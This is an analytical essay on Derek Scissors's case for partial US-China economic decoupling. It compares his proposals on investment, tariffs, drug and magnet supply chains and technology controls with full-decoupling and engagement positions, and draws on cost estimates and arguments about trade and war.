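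The episode suggests a problem with the order of Scissors's programme. CSIS attributes China's restrictions to American semiconductor controls as well as tariffs, and finds that the need to bargain for rare earths has repeatedly held back American use of export controls. Scissors strongly favours such controls, but in 2022 he gave moving supply chains a lower priority. A government that restricts technology before it has other sources of magnets may soon have to lift the restrictions. His plan for slowly rising tax penalties also carries a risk, because it would give Beijing years of notice that its leverage was running out.

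### The business he would keep

Outside the critical sectors and chosen chains, Scissors would let most business continue. He told O'Brien that he did not mind American investment in Chinese consumer products, even "another $150 billion a year". That is more in one year than the stock of American direct investment in mainland China at the end of 2022. He also approved of investment in services for the elderly, which he expected to become the world's biggest market. He said the United States should not have a powerful pro-China business lobby, but investors with that much money in China would have a strong reason to form one.

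Scissors accepts that Americans gain from ordinary imports. In 2019 he called the existing tariffs "overly broad", and in 2023 he noted that copying China's trade barriers would greatly raise consumer costs. He also doesn't think a trade deficit is harmful in itself. A country that spends more than it saves will import more than it exports, so he would start by reducing government borrowing. He says much less about ordinary exports such as crops, and the export limits he proposes concern technology.

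### Tariffs and trade deals

Trump wanted his first-term tariffs, which reached 25 percent on most Chinese imports, to reduce the trade deficit with China. Scissors thought this was the wrong goal, but said in 2022 that Trump had failed "on his own terms" because the deficit was larger than when he took office. It was slightly larger by then. The goods deficit was about $347 billion in 2016, fell to about $310 billion in 2020 and rose to about $353 billion in 2021, after Trump had left. Scissors's other evidence is stronger. China never met the purchase targets in the 2020 trade deal, and American holdings of Chinese securities more than doubled during Trump's term.

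The tariffs also failed to address intellectual property theft, the subject of the investigation that led to them. Scissors told the House that a Chinese company paid the same rate whether or not it had benefited from theft, so it had no reason to change.

Scissors also objected that Trump's 2025 tariffs, which taxed many countries according to their trade balances, made Chinese goods more competitive against goods from countries that might replace China as a supplier. He wanted tariffs on those countries to return to their level before Trump.

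Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, argues that American trade restrictions since 2018 have cost a great deal and barely altered China's course. Scissors could accept much of that about tariffs and still want narrower, harsher measures. But the economist Adam Wolfe raised an objection that applies to those too. He told a 2025 hearing that American tariffs and sanctions were a main reason Beijing had decided to make nearly everything at home (Zhao, *Trump China tariff policy ill-suited to supply chain problems, US panel told*). Scissors dates China's explicit aim of relying less on the world to 2018, the year the tariffs began, which fits Wolfe's account. His case is better supported by the fact that China set up its first dedicated semiconductor fund in 2014, before the tariffs.

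Scissors and Cooper (2025) wrote in *Trump is placating China* that Trump's second-term policy started out aggressive but quickly changed. According to AEI's *Great Powers Collide*, they saw the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips as the latest case of the administration caving to Chinese pressure.

Trump and Xi agreed on new trade and investment mechanisms in September 2026 but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Washington has also turned to new tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. Kennedy and Reade argue in *Section 301 Tariffs and China* (2026) that these tariffs make it harder to work with allies. Scissors's detailed criticism of tariffs predates both developments, though AEI billed one of his television appearances that September as a discussion of "Trump's Weakness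 on Chinese Overcapacity".

Some Republicans would go further and end permanent normal trade relations, which guarantee Chinese goods ordinary American tariff rates. Congress granted China this status in 2000. *Moolenaar Introduces Legislation to Revoke China's Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2024), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, presents that vote as a failed gamble on Chinese liberalisation.

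Scissors takes no clear position on revoking the status in his 2019 essay, 2022 interview, 2023 testimony or 2025 report. His principles can support either side. Revocation would write lasting discrimination against China into law, which he wants, but would raise tariffs on shoes as well as medicines. It would also not address Chinese chemicals that reach Americans in drugs made in Ireland or India.

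## How his position differs from full decoupling and from engagement

Two plans would revoke China's normal trade status, a step on which Scissors takes no clear position. *A Hard Break from China* (2023), by American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy, would also forbid most investment in both directions. In *The United States Needs to Strategically Decouple from China* (2023), Robert Lighthizer, US Trade Representative in Trump's first term, asked Congress for tariffs high enough to balance trade between the two countries.

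Even these plans would not fully decouple the two economies. American Compass thinks basic trade can still benefit both countries if it is balanced, and Lighthizer would let Americans own shares in Chinese companies that disclose enough about themselves.

### Five cases

An asterisk marks an answer that the author did not give directly but that follows from the rest of the proposal. All the answers under engagement follow from its definition.

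| | Scissors | American Compass | Lighthizer | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding a Chinese chip plant | Ban* | Ban | Screen, with power to block | Allow unless the military benefits* |
| Funding a consumer-goods firm | Allow | Ban | Probably allow* | Allow* |
| Buying Chinese shares | Ban in critical sectors | Bar from US exchanges and funds | Allow if disclosure is adequate | Allow* |
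| Importing drug ingredients | End Chinese supply | High tariffs* | High tariffs* | Allow* |
| Importing household goods | Allow* | Higher tariffs | Higher tariffs | Allow* |

Scissors is the strictest on drug ingredients, so his position is not simply halfway between the others. He wants no Chinese supply, and a tariff still lets some in. He may also be stricter than American Compass on shares in critical sectors. American Compass takes its definition of a banned investment from CFIUS, which exempts passive stakes below 10 percent, so an American might still be able to buy a few shares directly in Hong Kong.

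Scissors and American Compass disagree most sharply over consumer-goods firms. American Compass argues that Chinese economic influence would erode American liberty even if China disarmed, because companies will serve whichever government controls their profits. Its best example is Apple. Chinese regulators shut Apple's book and film stores in 2016 and threatened its other services. Apple then secretly agreed to invest $275 billion in China over five years and promised to help Chinese manufacturers develop advanced techniques.

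This example is awkward for Scissors because Apple sells consumer products, yet it passed on valuable skills under the agreement. His policy could forbid the training and permit the sales, but officials would first have to find out about the agreement. American Compass avoids that problem with a general ban. But it concedes that nearly every step it recommends would fail a conventional cost-benefit test, and it offers no other way to tell when the harm is too great.

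Lighthizer is more concerned with the transfer of American wealth and jobs. He cites research that attributes about 2.4 million job losses between 1999 and 2011 to Chinese imports. He also defends the first-term tariffs that Scissors considers a failure. Imports of the taxed goods from China fell by 13 percent on average between 2018 and 2021, and he says the later rise in the deficit came from goods that the tariffs did not cover.

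Balancing trade with China would be a drastic change. According to American Compass, the United States bought $537 billion of goods from China in 2022 and sold it $154 billion. Unless exports grew, imports would have to fall by 71 percent, and by more if China retaliated. Such cuts would affect many ordinary household goods. Scissors sees no harm in a trade deficit as such, so he has no reason to accept them.

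### Why Scissors stops short

Scissors told O'Brien that comprehensive decoupling was possible but would be a bad idea and "very painful". He did not want the United States to start a sudden break, but thought Xi could force one by attacking Taiwan. He considered an attack more likely around 2027, if Xi felt his political position was threatened. He said American companies would still want to do business in China during such a war but would not be able to.

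The prospect of war is a reason to act early on goods that Americans can't do without. It also raises doubts about how much trade and investment Scissors would leave alone. A war would cut off every Chinese import at once, not just three or four supply chains, and investors could lose everything they had put into Chinese consumer companies. He can fairly answer that a country can get through a shortage of toys much more easily than a shortage of antibiotics.

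### What full decoupling would cost

Scissors did not estimate how much economic harm decoupling would cause. Among the sources his critics and allies use, *Understanding US-China Decoupling*, a 2021 study by Rhodium Group with the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates what each of a series of hypothetical breaks in trade, investment and travel would cost the United States, then does the same for four industries.

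| Hypothetical break | Estimated American loss |
|---|---|
| 25 percent tariffs on all trade in both directions | $190 billion of GDP a year by 2025 |
| Sale of half of American direct investment in China | $25 billion a year in capital gains, plus a one-time GDP loss of up to $500 billion |
| Half the previous Chinese spending on travel and education | $15–30 billion a year in service exports |
| No aircraft or aviation services sold to China | $38–51 billion of output a year |
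| No chips sold to China | $54–124 billion of output |
| Tariffs on chemicals | $10 billion to more than $30 billion, mostly output |
| Loss of the Chinese market for medical devices | $23.6 billion of revenue a year |

Adding up the losses would be a mistake because they overlap, and some are measured in GDP while others are measured in revenue. The first three cases also fall short of full decoupling, since trade continues under a 25 percent tariff and half the investment stays. The $190 billion is about 0.6 percent of American GDP, a serious but not ruinous loss. Rhodium Group still judged the cost of anything close to full decoupling "uncomfortably high". It could not put a number on lost innovation, relied on models from before the pandemic, and left out any gain or loss in security.

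The cost of Scissors's plan depends on which ties the government cuts, so it also can't be estimated by taking a fraction of these figures. He would leave most consumer business alone, which would avoid large losses, but the goods and technologies he would restrict are often the hardest to replace or the most profitable to sell. China could also retaliate against industries not on his list, as it did with magnets.

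Most economic models are too crude to settle the matter. The Federal Reserve (2025) pointed out in a research note that these models usually divide countries into blocs and apply the same barriers to every product, in both directions. Real fragmentation is uneven, and Scissors proposes barriers that are deliberately uneven.

Newer estimates have the same limitation. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026), a former US ambassador to Russia who favours selective decoupling himself, puts the cost of a sharp or complete break at more than $1 trillion in American sales over a decade. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated that fragmentation could cut world GDP by 7 percent, according to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Interconnections in a Fragmenting Global Economy*, but that estimate is for the whole world economy, not for a break between two countries.

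### The case for keeping ties

Defenders of engagement begin with the gains from trade, which have been very large for the United States as a whole, though some workers and industries lost heavily. Scissors accepts much of this, so he and they disagree mainly about technology.

Chip companies argue that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so a smaller market leaves less money for the next design. Rhodium Group estimated that losing all Chinese customers would put $12 billion of the industry's research spending and more than 100,000 jobs at risk.

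Scissors told O'Brien that the Commerce Department was putting such sales above the national interest, and that allies would never act until Washington did.

That answers only half of the objection, because American firms still lose the revenue even if allies follow and foreign competitors can't take the lost sales. Washington could replace the $12 billion in research money, which is small next to the $54 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for semiconductors, but Scissors is wary of subsidies. The objection is weaker for the most advanced AI chips. Washington made adequate domestic supply a condition of selling Nvidia's H200 to China, which suggests that the company has plenty of other customers.

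A newer argument for engagement is that China can retaliate. Phenomenal World (2026) argued in June that supporters of broad restrictions had already lost, because China's rare earth controls proved that Washington could not win the economic war it had started. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) compare the situation to nuclear deterrence, because each country can seriously damage the other's economy, neither has done all the damage it could, and fear of that damage now prevents further decoupling.

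This is probably the strongest current argument against Scissors's technology restrictions. But it is a poor argument against moving supply chains, because a country that fears being cut off from magnets has good reason to find another supplier.

### Trade and the risk of war

Some supporters of engagement also think that weaker economic ties make war more likely. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, who became the IMF's economic counsellor in 2022, argued in *The world’s superpowers are scrambling for an edge* (The Straits Times, 2026) that trade wars and armed conflicts are connected. He thinks governments could start repairing relations by dealing with their economic disputes.

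The usual reasoning is that trade gives both sides more to lose from war. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (2025), a working paper from the French research centre CEPII, works this out in a model in which two leaders bargain to avoid a war. Each country's loss from fighting is the difference between its consumption in peace and in war. The leader who reports the greater loss must make a concession to the other. Both therefore have a reason to understate their losses, and if they do so too much, the talks fail and war follows.

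Trade in such a model gives both countries more to lose from war, which is a reason to avoid it, but the country that depends more on trade also has to concede more. Scissors's plan to move drug and magnet production out of China would therefore strengthen the American position in a crisis. Cutting China off from American technology, however, could weaken deterrence, because China would no longer have that access to lose in a war. The consumer trade and investment he would keep still give both countries something to lose.

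History gives limited support to the idea that trade deters conflict. Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist also affiliated with AEI, notes in *The Unraveling Economic Order* (2025) that the first era of globalisation ended with the First World War. He argues that open trade helps rivals grow and so undermines the balance of power on which it depends. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Small states are the best bet for keeping world at peace* adds that imports from China turned many displaced American workers towards nationalism, so integration can make rivalry worse.

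Scissors did not address this argument directly in the 2022 interview, but he gave grounds for a reply when he said that Xi was willing to sacrifice growth for control and cared less about growth than his predecessors had. If so, the threat of economic loss would deter Xi less than it would have deterred them. It would still deter him somewhat, though, and even a small change in the odds of war over Taiwan could outweigh every cost in the Rhodium study.

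### Where the line falls

A more practical objection is that "partial" can mean almost anything. In his Carnegie Endowment report *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, Jon Bateman (2022) found that many people wanted a limited separation but few had explained in detail where the limits should be. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in the foreword whether limited separation meant cutting 15 percent of technology ties or 85 percent.

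Bateman fears that decoupling without a clear limit could get out of control. Other countries and companies would cut ties early to protect themselves from the next American restriction, and political influence within the United States would shift to people who wanted more decoupling. He would restrict a technology when China is close to gaining a unique, important and lasting advantage in it, and use the time gained to invest at home. He thinks 5G telephone networks met this test, because countries were about to install Chinese equipment that they would keep for years. He would have let TikTok stay under Chinese ownership, pending further study.

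By specifying three to six critical sectors, Scissors is more precise than most of the people Bateman had in mind. But he leaves the choice of sectors to Congress, and limiting their number does not answer Schmidt's question. "Semiconductors" could mean only the chips that train AI, or it could include the ones in washing machines. Five sectors might cover 15 percent of technology ties if defined narrowly, or most of them if defined broadly.

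*Partial Disengagement* (Boustany and Friedberg 2019) offers a better way than Scissors's to choose which supply chains to act on. Charles Boustany, a former Republican congressman, and Friedberg wrote the report for a task force they led at the National Bureau of Asian Research. They propose that officials plan for several emergencies, including a long conventional war with China, and work out which weapons, drugs and other goods would run short. The government could then stockpile those goods, buy them from allies or support production at home. Scissors could adopt this test without changing much else in his plan.

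The two plans are otherwise quite similar. Like Scissors, Boustany and Friedberg would keep trading household goods, and they proposed lower tariffs on clothing, toys, furniture and consumer electronics if China dropped its tariffs on American farm products and raw materials. Scissors was stricter on electronics that year and wanted much of the industry to leave China. Boustany and Friedberg rely more on public spending on research and education, while Scissors told O'Brien that borrowing for domestic programmes "is not competing with China". Their report does not cover American purchases of Chinese securities, which are central to Scissors's case.

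Short lists would probably not stay short. The investment restrictions grew from three technologies to five within a year, and Scissors has added rare earths and low-end chips to his concerns. Boustany and Friedberg warned that almost any industry can claim to be essential to defence, citing Trump's tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium as an example.

Supply chains add to the pressure to expand partial decoupling. Hu and Lai (2026) find in *The New Geography of America's China Dependence* that China's direct share of American imports has fallen sharply, but that many goods from Vietnam, Mexico and India still rely on Chinese parts and machinery. Officials would have to trace inputs through many other industries to remove China from even one supply chain.

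Scissors wants the list of sectors set in statute, which is his best protection against the list growing. Congress struggles to agree on China policy, so it would add sectors slowly, and a firm cap would force it to drop one sector before adding another. His fallback, which ties the ban to past licence refusals, lacks this protection because a single refusal could add a new activity to the ban.

Friedberg has moved towards a broader break with China than Scissors has advocated. In 2019 he and Boustany wanted to keep pressing China to open its economy, although they doubted that it would. By 2025 Friedberg was arguing that the democracies should rebuild an open trading system among themselves and "extrude" China from it. The National Interest's *After Globalization* (2026), which also goes further than Scissors, makes a similar case for limiting economic integration to countries that meet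 American free-market and geopolitical standards.
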